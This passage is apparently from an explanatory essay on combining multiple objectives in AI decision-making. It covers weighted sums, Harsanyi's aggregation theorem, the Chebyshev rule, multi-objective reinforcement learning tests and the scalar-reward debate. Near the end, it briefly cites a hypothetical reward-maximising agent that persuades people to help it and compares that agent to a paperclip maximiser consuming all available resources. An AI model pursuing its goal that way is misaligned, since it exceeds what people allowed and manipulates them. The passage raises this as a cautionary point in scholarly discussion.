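w₁EU₁(p) + w₂EU₂(p) = the expected value of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ under p.

A firm that uses a weighted sum therefore meets all four conditions.

Other ways of combining the scores can violate independence. Suppose the firm wants to neglect neither value, so it judges each policy by the lower of its two expected scores. A and B both get 0, so the firm is indifferent between them. Independence then requires that tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B be as good as following B. But the coin toss has an expected score of 5 on each value, so the firm prefers it to either policy.

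Adding the square roots of the expected scores causes the same problem, because A and B each total about 3.2 and the mixture totals about 4.5. In general, when transformed scores are added, the transformation must be linear if the individual scores and the combined score are all expected utilities (Pitis, 2023, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*).

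The firm that judges policies by their lowest score still chooses a Pareto-optimal policy. Its best choice is to follow D with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11, which scores about 6.36 on both dimensions. As the theorem requires, this policy maximises a weighted sum, with w = 4/11. But D, B and every mixture of the two have the same total at that weight, so maximising the weighted sum would not by itself lead a system to the firm's choice.

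Nisan presents the Pareto-weights theorem as a reason to start meeting the four conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no such reason. If a policy maximises no weighted sum, it is not Pareto optimal, so another policy offers more of something the firm values and no less of anything else. For example, the coin toss between A and B has a weighted sum of 5 whatever the weight, while D's is at least 6. A firm can see that D is better without having any opinion about the independence condition.

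One reader of the post replied that Nisan had assumed for each value what he wanted to derive for all of them together. This is partly right, because he assumes that the firm wants to maximise expected speed when only speed is at stake, and expected care when only care is. That assumption excludes values whose importance depends on one another. But Nisan does not assume that the firm has an overall utility function; he derives this from the theorem.

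### Harsanyi's theorem

A firm's values all belong to the firm, but a system may also have to serve several people who want different things. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum for this case. He had a society in mind, but the theorem applies equally to an AI system that chooses on people's behalf. It has three assumptions:

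1. Each person's preferences between lotteries meet the four conditions.
2. The system's preferences between the same lotteries also meet them.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the system. This is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that the system's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, plus a constant:

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ.

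According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which prompted others to prove the theorem in a variety of ways. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive derivation about sharing out fruit, and the same steps work for parcels. Ann and Bob are two customers, each with a utility of 0 for a damaged parcel and 1 for one that arrives on time. A late parcel is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.6 to Bob. A coin toss decides what happens under each of two lotteries:

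| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Both parcels late | Both parcels damaged |
| Apart | Ann's late, Bob's damaged | Ann's damaged, Bob's late |

Under either lottery, each customer has an even chance of a late parcel and an even chance of a damaged one. Both are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, and by Pareto indifference the system is too. Since the system ranks lotteries by expected utility, and each result has a probability of one half,

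U(both late) + U(both damaged) = U(only Ann's damaged) + U(only Bob's damaged),

where the undamaged parcel on the right-hand side is late. If we set U(both damaged) at 0, the value of two late parcels is the sum of what each is worth when the other parcel is damaged.

The weights come from a similar comparison. Ann is indifferent between a late parcel and a 0.8 chance of an on-time one, with a damaged parcel otherwise. If Bob's parcel is damaged either way, he is indifferent too. The system must then value a late parcel for Ann and a damaged one for Bob at 0.8 times Ann's weight, which is the value it assigns when Ann's parcel is on time and Bob's is damaged. Bob's weight is the value it assigns when his parcel is on time and Ann's is damaged, so two late parcels are worth 0.8 × Ann's weight + 0.6 × Bob's weight.

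Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof that also covers cases where the system cannot vary one person's outcome separately. If the system's utility function were not a weighted sum of people's utility functions plus a constant, some small shift of probability between outcomes would change the system's expected utility but nobody else's. For example, the system might prefer red vans to blue ones although no customer cared about the colour. This would break Pareto indifference, which requires the system to be indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is.

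Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. A system that minimised the sum of everyone's utilities would satisfy it, because the system would be indifferent whenever everyone else was. Pitis chooses this weak condition so that a group can count a sociopath's preferences against an option. Hänni shows that no weight has to be negative if the system must rank p at least as high as q whenever everyone does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also require the system to prefer p to q when everyone ranks p at least as high and at least one person prefers it, which allows every weight to be positive.

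Harsanyi assumes that the system has an expected-utility function and derives the form it must take. The Pareto-weights theorem requires no assumptions about the system's preferences, but it only guarantees weights that fit a given Pareto-optimal policy. Harsanyi's stronger assumptions lead to the stronger conclusion that the same weights apply to every lottery the system could face.

#### Objections to Harsanyi's assumptions

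*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI serving many people, defends a version of the Pareto condition as common sense, since it would be odd to claim that a group does not prefer an option that every member prefers. But someone who dislikes unequal treatment might prefer the Together lottery to Apart, because Apart always leaves exactly one customer with a damaged parcel. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention philosophers who accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain and reject it under uncertainty. In the parcel example, though, a system that chose Together would be giving something up for an equality that neither customer had asked for.

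The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to a group's choices. Suppose the firm has one replacement part and two customers, Ann and Bob, with equally strong claims to it. With equal weights, the system is indifferent between giving the part to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but preferring it violates independence, just as the firm violated it by looking only at the lowest expected score. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces a line of criticism to Diamond and notes that Harsanyi responded in 1975.

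As with the Allais choices, a designer could keep independence by treating "Ann gets the part after a coin toss" and "Ann gets the part without a coin toss" as different outcomes. But if the system's values depend on how it made the choice, the score of a random mixture of two policies is no longer the average of their scores, and the convexity condition of the Pareto-weights theorem fails. In the discussion of his post, Nisan rules out such values by assuming that the agent does not care about its own coin tosses.

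Harsanyi saw his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, summarises Amartya Sen and John Weymark's reply that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but did not connect those utilities to well-being. This objection does not affect the mathematics. Savage's warning against confusing these utilities with older notions of utility also applies to their sum.

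The theorem also requires everyone to have complete preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes work by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon on combining the preferences of people who each have a set of utility functions.

### Choosing the weights

Neither theorem gives the designer particular weights, and Pareto optimality does not guarantee a good policy. Policy A is Pareto optimal even though it scores 0 for care. A policy with scores of 6.9 and 5.9 is not Pareto optimal, because D beats it, but almost any firm would prefer it to A. A reader made the same complaint about Nisan's theorem, arguing that a procedure that guarantees a Pareto-optimal result can be worse than one that usually comes close to a good result.

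We can find a single firm's weights with a standard gamble. Suppose one option is certain to score 10 for speed and 0 for care, and another scores 10 on both with probability c and 0 on both otherwise. We ask the firm which value of c would make it indifferent between the two. If the weights add up to 1 and w is the weight on speed, the certain option is worth 10w and the gamble 10c, so w = c. A firm that answers 0.4 should choose D.

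We can check the answer by asking the same question about an outcome certain to score 0 for speed and 10 for care. The firm should be indifferent when the probability is 0.6. If it gives a different number and has not made a mistake, no weighted sum of these scores represents its preferences.

When the utilities belong to different people, each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the system makes the same choices. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can build the weights into the scales and simply add the utilities. Someone still has to decide how much a gain for Ann counts against a loss for Bob. Developers who pool many people's ratings into one function make that decision even if they never write down a weight.

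### When the available options change

Suppose a sales manager values only speed, a claims manager values only care, and they choose policies by Nash bargaining. This rule picks the policy with the highest product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement, which here is 0 for each. On an ordinary day the available policies are A, B and D, and the managers agree on D, whose product is 42. On a snowy day the only policies are A and F, which scores 0 for speed and 3 for care. The managers then agree on an even mixture of A and F, which scores 5 for speed and 1.5 for care.

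Both agreements are Pareto optimal for the options available that day, but no single weight on speed explains both. D maximises the weighted sum only if the weight is at least 4/11, or about 0.36. The mixture of A and F maximises it only if A and F tie, which happens when the weight is 3/13, or about 0.23. A procedure can therefore choose a Pareto-optimal option from every menu without being equivalent to maximising any one weighted sum. Wei Dai and others raised this objection in the comments on Nisan's post.

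Nisan replied that an agent with a prior over menus (a probability for each set of options it might face) can compare whole procedures. If half of all days are snowy, for example, it can compare the managers' bargains with a plan that uses a weight of 4/11 every day. B and D tie at that weight on ordinary days, so the plan may use an even mixture of the two.

| Procedure | Ordinary day | Snowy day | Average |
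|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain each day | D: speed 7, care 6 | Even mixture of A and F: speed 5, care 1.5 | Speed 6, care 3.75 |
| Fixed weight of 4/11 | Even mixture of B and D: speed 3.5, care 8 | A: speed 10, care 0 | Speed 6.75, care 4 |

Both managers do better on average with fixed weights than by bargaining afresh every day, which is wasteful for the same reason as letting each depot use its own exchange rate. Care requires giving up more on snowy days, so the firm does better to get it on ordinary days. Relatedly, Hänni notes that a probability distribution over the choices an agent will face makes a stricter Pareto condition possible.

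Wei Dai answered that the managers could bargain once over the whole plan. They would then get a Pareto-optimal result, but the weights would depend on the forecast. The bargain corresponds to a weight of 4/11 if half of all days are snowy, and 3/13 if nine in ten are. The managers also have to find the Pareto front and agree on a point on it before they can work out the weight. A system that maximises expected utility with that weight would only repeat their work, and it might choose a different plan because of the ties.

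Both have a point. For any one forecast, a firm that can commit to a plan loses nothing by using fixed weights. But that does not mean the firm should decide by choosing weights, and Nisan and Wei Dai later agreed that part of their dispute came from mixing up these two claims. In practice, much depends on where the weights came from. A snowy winter is no reason to change weights that express what the firm would give up for a point of care, but it may be a reason to change weights that two managers agreed on as a bargain.

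### Different beliefs and different patience

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. Critch and Russell show what can go wrong when people assign different ones. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

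If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so they both prefer this bet.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake. If her weight is above 2/3, it gives Alice the whole cake, and if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two divisions and could choose between them based on the cake's colour, but one of the owners would still expect a utility of no more than 20.

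The Pareto-weights theorem still holds, because the bet maximises a weighted sum of the expectations Alice and Bob have beforehand. With equal weights, the bet totals 27 and splitting totals 20. But Alice and Bob calculate those expectations with different probabilities. The robot's own expected total for the bet, with equal weights, is 15 whatever it believes about the colour.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal robot must judge each owner's prospects by that owner's beliefs and change the owners' weights as it makes observations. The robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner initially gave to what it observed. Suppose the weights start equal, and Alice gave a red cake probability 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with nine times Bob's weight and gets the whole cake. When the owners have the same beliefs, both weights are multiplied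 by the same factor, so their ratio never changes and Harsanyi's fixed weights are correct.

It is less clear that a designer should want a robot to do this. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob each know what the other believes and still disagree. Whoever loses the bet must also keep accepting a robot that now gives them less weight. And the bet looks good only by the owners' own beliefs. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it can calculate that each owner will get 15 on average from the bet and 20 from splitting. Pitis takes the value of better information as a reason to try to unify the probabilities, for example by using the system's. The delivery firm avoids the problem as long as it uses one set of forecasts to score both speed and care.

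Fixed weights can also fail when values differ in how much they lose by waiting. In Pitis's example, someone can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 but loses half its value for each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. Adding the two values gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
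| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the totals will be the same tomorrow, so the person will put off work again each day and end up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that if the values may discount the future at different rates, no way of combining them can always satisfy the four conditions and Pareto indifference while also keeping the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. He solves this by letting the combined reward depend on what the agent has already done, which takes one extra parameter for each value. For example, an agent that remembers having played yesterday can then go to work today.

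## Checking whether fixed weights miss good options

Any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the firm's values if the firm can randomise between policies. Suppose the firm's insurer forbids randomising by requiring every van to follow one fixed policy. Suppose also that the steady policy D is no longer available, so the firm must choose between driving at full speed, driving very slowly, and a mediocre compromise, C.

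| Policy | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| A: drive flat out | 10 | 0 |
| B: crawl | 0 | 10 |
| C: compromise | 4 | 4 |

C is Pareto optimal, because A takes less care and B is slower, but no weights give it the highest total. If w is the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on care, A totals 10w, B totals 10(1 − w), and C totals 4 for every w. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so A or B always totals at least 5. A firm that searched for options by trying different weights would never find C.

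How much this matters depends on whether the firm can randomise, and on whether it cares about average scores or what happens on each trip.

### What randomising adds

If the insurer relents, the firm can toss a coin between A and B and average 5 on each value, which beats C on both. More generally, if no weights select an option on a finite list, some mixture of the other options has a higher average on every value. Otherwise, by the separating-line proof, some weights would select that option.

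On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B. This inward dip makes the front non-convex, and mixtures fill it in.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result for an agent that acts over many steps, with finitely many situations and actions. If the agent's policies may randomise, the average scores it can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. A policy is then Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the scores with every weight above zero. If the agent may use only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, positive weights can miss some Pareto-optimal ones.

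For other convex shapes, some Pareto-optimal policies need a weight of zero. For example, on a front shaped like a quarter circle, the fastest policy maximises a weighted sum only if care has zero weight. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that no Pareto-optimal policy needs a zero weight on a polytope. Any policy that does at least as well as a Pareto-optimal policy on every dimension must have the same scores, so the Pareto-optimal policy has the highest total score among such policies. By linear programming duality, each "at least as well" requirement can be replaced by an extra weight of zero or more on that dimension. The policy therefore maximises a weighted sum in which each dimension's weight is 1 plus its extra weight, which is always positive.

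The agent's average scores depend only on how often it takes each action in each situation. It can achieve the right frequencies by randomising each time it acts, so it does not have to remember a coin toss.

This convenience disappears if the scores come from different models of the world, such as two rival forecasts. In an example from Grand-Clément, the two forecasts swap the effects of two actions. An agent that takes one action and then the other scores 1 under the first forecast and 2 under the second. An agent that chooses between the actions with the same probabilities every time must score 0 under the second forecast to score 1 under the first. Weights can still reach every compromise if the agent remembers its past actions, but finding the best policy for given weights is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

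### The claim that weighted sums provably fail

Fixed weights can miss a good trade-off, as they do with the three policies in the table. Machine-learning papers often make this point. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that a weighted sum "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". But this doesn't mean that weighted sums fail in reinforcement learning generally, because the average scores of randomised policies form a front with no dip in it.

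Lu and colleagues think the problem is especially serious for language models, because the relation between a network's parameters and its scores is highly non-convex. However, the set of achievable scores can be convex even when that relation is not. A language model also samples its words at random, so its policy is already randomised. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that varying the weights reaches the whole front in reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, a common setup in language-model training. The proof assumes that the policy can be any rule and that training finds the best one, and both assumptions may fail for a real network.

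Lu and colleagues' experiments leave open whether fixed weights miss good options. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and compared three fixed weightings with a method that boosted the reward whenever the model reached a new trade-off. With one training algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, the method raised average accuracy from 0.789 to 0.805 and made answers slightly shorter and clearer. With another algorithm and the same weights, accuracy barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.829, while the average answer grew from 677 to 813 tokens (words or parts of words) and became less clear.

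If three weightings all miss a given trade-off, other fixed weights might still reach it. Lu and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason why changing the weights during training might help. A model learns some objectives quickly, and if the weights are fixed, training effort still goes to those objectives afterwards.

Even when every good option can be reached with some choice of weights, a search over weights may find only a few of them. Suppose we search the earlier menu of A, B and D using speed weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. B scores highest at four of the eleven weights, D at three and A at four. The search misses the mixtures of B and D, which are optimal only at a weight of exactly 4/11, and the mixtures of D and A, which are optimal only at exactly 2/3. Even at those weights, the mixtures only tie with the policies they combine. Qiu and colleagues point out that a designer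 would have to find all the tied policies, whereas a training run normally returns one. The penalty that Jiang and colleagues study removes the ties, but evenly spaced weights can still produce solutions that bunch together on one part of the front. Their method measures the distances between neighbouring solutions and moves the weights towards the gaps.

Some users will also refuse to randomise. Grand-Clément gives the example of healthcare, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator had chosen part of a patient's treatment. The delivery firm could get the same averages without randomising by driving at full speed on odd dates and very slowly on even ones. This policy is deterministic as long as the date counts as part of the situation. If the firm dislikes this plan too, it probably objects to something other than chance. It may care about each day's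 deliveries, which the average scores do not describe.

### Average utility and the utility of an average

Suppose the value of a trip is its speed score multiplied by its care score. A fast trip that breaks everything is then worth nothing, as is a careful trip that arrives far too late. Suppose too that every trip under A, B or C gets exactly the scores in the table above.

| Policy | Average speed and care | Average value of a trip | Average speed × average care |
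|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 and 5 | 0 | 25 |

Each trip under the coin toss is either fast and careless or careful and slow, so each is worth 0. The coin toss looked better than C when the firm compared average scores, but the 25 comes from multiplying two averages, and no trip has those scores.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two calculations. If E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and u is the utility function, then

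average utility = E[u(scores of one run)]

utility of the average = u(E[scores of one run]).

They recommend using the average utility when each run matters by itself, and the utility of the average result when the user cares about the average over many runs. The two are equal if u is a weighted sum, so the firm didn't have to choose between them while it used fixed weights.

Speed times care is a scalar utility function, and a firm that ranks policies by their average value on this function meets all four conditions. The firm ranks C first even if it may randomise, because a mixture of the three policies averages trips worth 0, 0 and 16 and so cannot have a higher average than C. No weighted sum of speed and care can put C first, so a designer who used fixed weights would choose a policy whose trips are all worth 0 to the firm.

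The utility of the average can break independence, as judging policies by their lowest average score did. It also doesn't depend on how often the firm tosses the coin, which can matter. Suppose a contract pays the firm its average speed times its average care over a year. If the firm tosses a coin every morning, both averages will be close to 5 and the contract will pay about 25. If it tosses once on 1 January and keeps to the result all year, one average will be 0 and the contract will pay nothing. The utility of the average is 25 in both cases. The firm can avoid this mistake by treating the whole year as the outcome and averaging utility over the possible years, which gives about 25 for daily tosses and 0 for a single toss.

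### A question that tests for additivity

The firm may not know whether its utility function is a sum, a product or something else, but a question about two lotteries can help. A utility function is additive if it has a separate part for each dimension:

u(speed, care) = f(speed) + g(care).

Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that an expected-utility function has this form exactly when the ranking of lotteries depends only on the chances of each speed score and the chances of each care score, and never on which scores occur together. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* made this a practical test. The interviewer offers two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss:

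| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Speed 10, care 10 | Speed 0, care 0 |
| Crossed | Speed 10, care 0 | Speed 0, care 10 |

The Matched lottery gives an even chance of scoring 10 on both speed and care or 0 on both. The Crossed lottery gives an even chance of scoring 10 on speed and 0 on care, or the reverse. The odds for speed alone are the same in both lotteries, as are the odds for care alone, so a firm with an additive utility function is indifferent between them. A firm that multiplies speed by care prefers Matched, because its expected value is 50 and that of Crossed is 0.

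Two firms from the start of the discussion face the same kind of question, with "on time" and "intact" replacing the scores of 10, and they answer it differently. The vase firm, which doesn't care when a smashed vase arrives, values Matched at 5 and Crossed at 3. The spare-parts firm, whose customers want even a broken part quickly, values both at 5.

The test works for the same reason as the comparison of Ann's and Bob's parcels. If the firm is still indifferent when any scores x and y replace the two 10s, then, with u(0, 0) set at 0,

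u(x, y) = u(x, 0) + u(0, y).

One clear preference between the lotteries rules out an additive function. A single indifference doesn't show that the function is additive, so the interviewer should repeat the question with other scores.

A firm that chooses Matched values speed more when care is high, while a firm that chooses Crossed mainly wants to avoid failing on both at once. In either case, the designer can try Keeney and Raiffa's next simplest form, which adds a multiple of the product of the two parts. The vase firm's utilities fit this form, since they equal 6 × intact + 4 × intact × on time when "intact" and "on time" each count as 1 or 0.

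An additive function is a weighted sum of the scores themselves only if f and g are straight lines. To check f, the function for speed, the interviewer holds care fixed and offers the firm a choice between a certain speed of 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. If the firm is indifferent, both here and at other levels, f is a straight line. If it prefers the certain 5, each further point of speed is worth less to it than the last, and f is concave.

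### Concave transforms and the Chebyshev rule

A concave function can rank C highest and still pass the additivity test. If the value of a trip is the square root of its speed plus the square root of its care, A and B are each worth about 3.16 and C is worth 4. A coin toss between A and B averages 3.16, so C is still the best choice. The toss beats C if the designer instead averages the scores before taking square roots, which is the method that violated independence earlier.

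In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favour concave functions that penalise losses more heavily than they reward gains, so that a system cannot easily justify damaging one value by improving another. For example, a function might value a gain of x at ln(1 + x) and a loss of x at 1 − eˣ. A gain of 3 is then worth about 1.4 and a loss of 3 about −19.1. The system would need a gain of about 194 million on another value to offset that loss.

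This protects each value, but the results depend heavily on the scales. With a weighted sum, a designer who changes a scale's units can keep the same choices by adjusting its weight. Here, if the designer doubles the number of points on every scale, the same loss becomes 6 points and its value falls to about −402, while the same gain is still worth only 1.9. The zero point also matters because it determines what counts as a loss. Smith and colleagues list both among the problems researchers still have to solve.

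The Chebyshev rule (some authors spell it "Tchebycheff") measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable score on each dimension. It multiplies each shortfall by that dimension's weight, looks only at the largest result, and picks the policy for which this is smallest:

Chebyshev score = largest of [weight × (best achievable score − the policy's score)].

The best achievable score here is 10 on each dimension. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for both A and B and 0.5 × 6 = 3 for C, so the rule selects C.

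Qiu and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the Chebyshev rule can find any Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies may randomise. The rule also gives the designer finer control than a weighted sum does. If the firm may mix A and B, a Chebyshev weight of 0.7 on speed selects the mixture that scores 7 for speed and 3 for care, and a weight of 0.6 selects the one that scores 6 and 4. A weighted sum selects A with either weight.

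The rule compares policies only by their largest shortfall, so it can miss improvements in other scores. A policy with scores of 4 and 6 would tie with C at equal weights, even though it takes more care and is just as fast. Choosing the tied policy with the highest total score solves this. Grand-Clément uses the same tie-break to prove that, among the policies whose lowest score is as high as possible, at least one is Pareto optimal.

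Applying the Chebyshev rule to average scores is another way to calculate the utility of an average, and it has the same problems. If the firm values each trip at speed multiplied by care, the rule would still rank the worthless coin toss above C. The rule is better for finding options than for expressing what the firm wants.

### Tests on a submarine and a set of rooms

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested how many trade-offs learning agents find in practice. In the test environment Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine to a treasure and loses a point for every step it takes. The more valuable treasures lie farther away. Shah and Jeewa used a version whose front dips inwards, tried 11 weightings of treasure against time, and averaged the results over 10 runs.

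Shah and Jeewa also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights. For each situation and action, it keeps the score lists that no other list beats, so a single training run can find many policies. Of the 10 trade-offs they count as optimal, linear weights found 2, the Chebyshev rule 3 and Pareto Q-learning 9.

The two trade-offs that linear weights found are the extremes: (1, −1), which takes the nearest treasure, and (18.61, −8.64), which goes far out. Each pair gives the treasure's value and the penalty for time, both discounted for delay. The one trade-off that Pareto Q-learning missed is (6.78, −7.46). An agent that went far out on about 33% of its dives and took the nearest treasure on the rest would average about (6.78, −3.51), which is the same treasure value with less than half the penalty. So missing this trade-off doesn't matter if the user cares about averages over many dives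 and allows randomising. But about two dives in three would bring back only the small treasure. Someone who has one dive and needs a treasure worth at least 5 would want the deterministic policy that linear weights can't find.

The choice of measure can hide the options that fixed weights miss. Researchers often compare methods by hypervolume. For two values, this is the area covered by all score pairs that at least one discovered policy matches or beats, bounded below by a poor reference point. Linear weights found only two of ten policies but still reached a hypervolume of 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97%.

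In theory, the Chebyshev rule could have found all ten trade-offs. The eleven weightings tested may not have included the weights needed to find them all, but learning also caused problems. The largest shortfall over a whole dive is not the sum of the largest shortfalls at each step, so a learner that applies the rule step by step may not find the policy that the rule would select. Shah and Jeewa also report that both the linear and the Chebyshev learners found some trade-offs during training and later lost them.

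The ranking of the two formulas reversed in Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shape. With 64 weightings, linear weights reached a hypervolume of 71.38, while the Chebyshev rule reached 49. Linear weights also found more trade-offs, although the paper gives the counts as 14 and 11 in its text and 12 and 9 in its results table. Nobody knows the true front for this environment, and Pareto Q-learning needed too much memory to run there. A learner will not necessarily find more trade-offs by using a formula that can reach all of them in principle.

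### Computing many policies and keeping the scores apart

A designer can compute many policies and let the user choose among them, instead of fixing the weights first. The simplest way is to repeat the training with different weights, as Shah and Jeewa did. In Four-Room, training with 64 weightings for 800,000 steps each takes 51.2 million training steps and yields at most 14 different trade-offs. The number of weightings also grows quickly with the number of values. If the weights vary in increments of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two values, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten.

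In Deep Sea Treasure, Pareto Q-learning settled after 60,000 steps, while the other learners each needed about 150,000 steps for every weighting. But Pareto Q-learning stores its sets of scores in a table, which becomes too large when there are many situations.

Another method is to train one network that takes the weights as an input, so the user can change them without retraining. However, the network may learn to ignore the weights and always behave in the same middling way. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that makes behaviour differ more when the weights differ more. It also keeps a separate value estimate for each objective and applies the weights late in each update. In the paper's tests, the objectives pulled the network in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and combining them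 early cancelled out much of what the network could have learned.

Ambadkar and colleagues report that, in their own tests, their single network outperformed collections of 200 networks and used up to 99% fewer parameters. The network still uses linear weights, so the results suggest that other linear methods missed trade-offs partly because of their training, not just the linear formula.

With several policies to choose from, the user may not need exact weights. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company considering a risky exploratory dig. The dig might cause the company to break a supply contract, and the managers can't say how much the damage to its reputation would cost. Suppose normal work earns 100, while the dig earns 160 but incurs a contract penalty of 30. The dig then earns 30 more than normal work, so it is better if the reputational damage costs less than 30. The managers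 only have to decide whether the damage would cost more or less than 30, which is much easier than estimating the exact cost.

A reader of the post by Smith and colleagues suggested that this is just ordinary learning with a more complicated objective, since one function turns the separate scores into a single number at the end. But the reader thought that keeping the scores separate lets people inspect them and change the combining function while the system is running. For instance, under equal weights, A has the same total as a policy that scores 5 on both values, and people can see that A takes no care at all only by looking at the separate scores. More scores don't necessarily make a system easier to predict, though. Smith and colleagues warn that the number of ways objectives can balance out grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

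The scores the designer keeps also limit which later changes the firm can evaluate. If the firm changes its weights, it can rank its existing policies again from their average scores. But if it decides to multiply speed by care, it needs the scores from individual trips. Two policies may both average 5 for speed and 5 for care, yet one can score 5 on both every trip, for a product of 25, while the other scores 0 on one of them every trip, for a product of 0.

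## Turning a utility function into a reward for each step

Suppose the firm values a trip at its total speed score multiplied by its total care score. Each trip has a leg in town and then a leg in the country. Driving a leg fast adds 4 to the speed score, and driving it carefully adds 4 to the care score. A trip with one fast leg and one careful leg is worth 4 × 4 = 16, and a trip with both legs driven fast or both driven carefully is worth 8 × 0 = 0.

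This is a scalar utility function over whole trips, but most learning algorithms can't use it directly. They need a reward at each step that depends only on the current state and action, which researchers call a Markov reward. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of a discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this example, a careful country leg makes the trip worth 16 after a fast town leg and 0 after a careful one. A Markov reward has to give that leg the same number in both cases.

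The restriction makes learning much easier. With Markov rewards, the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so an agent can work out a long plan one step at a time. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the history of rewards has more to do with these computational advantages than with which goals rewards can express.

### The reward hypothesis and the dispute over scalar reward

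Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This second claim is about what an agent might learn by pursuing a reward, rather than which goals a reward can express. In the paper's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, how to use tools and how to persuade people to help.

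In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but not that it could produce the full range of human language or social intelligence. They also think it dangerous to build a general AI this way. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system that uses all available resources to make paperclips. This danger is compatible with Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, since collecting pebbles could make an agent very capable and therefore dangerous.

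Part of the dispute is over whether a suitable scalar function exists. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent some lexicographic preferences, which is true but matters only to a designer willing to give up continuity. They also argue from biology that animals have several objectives, and that food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry. But a single function can represent this change in value if the state includes hunger.

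Silver and colleagues also write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and Vamplew and colleagues reply that linear weights can miss good trade-offs. This is a fair objection to weighted sums, but Silver and colleagues' claim is broader, because they include risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent.

The strongest argument for Vamplew's side is convenience. In the follow-up post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that separate rewards are easier to specify and let an agent explain its trade-offs. If people's values change, an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly, while one that has seen only the combined reward must learn again. They concede that separate rewards usually take more computation.

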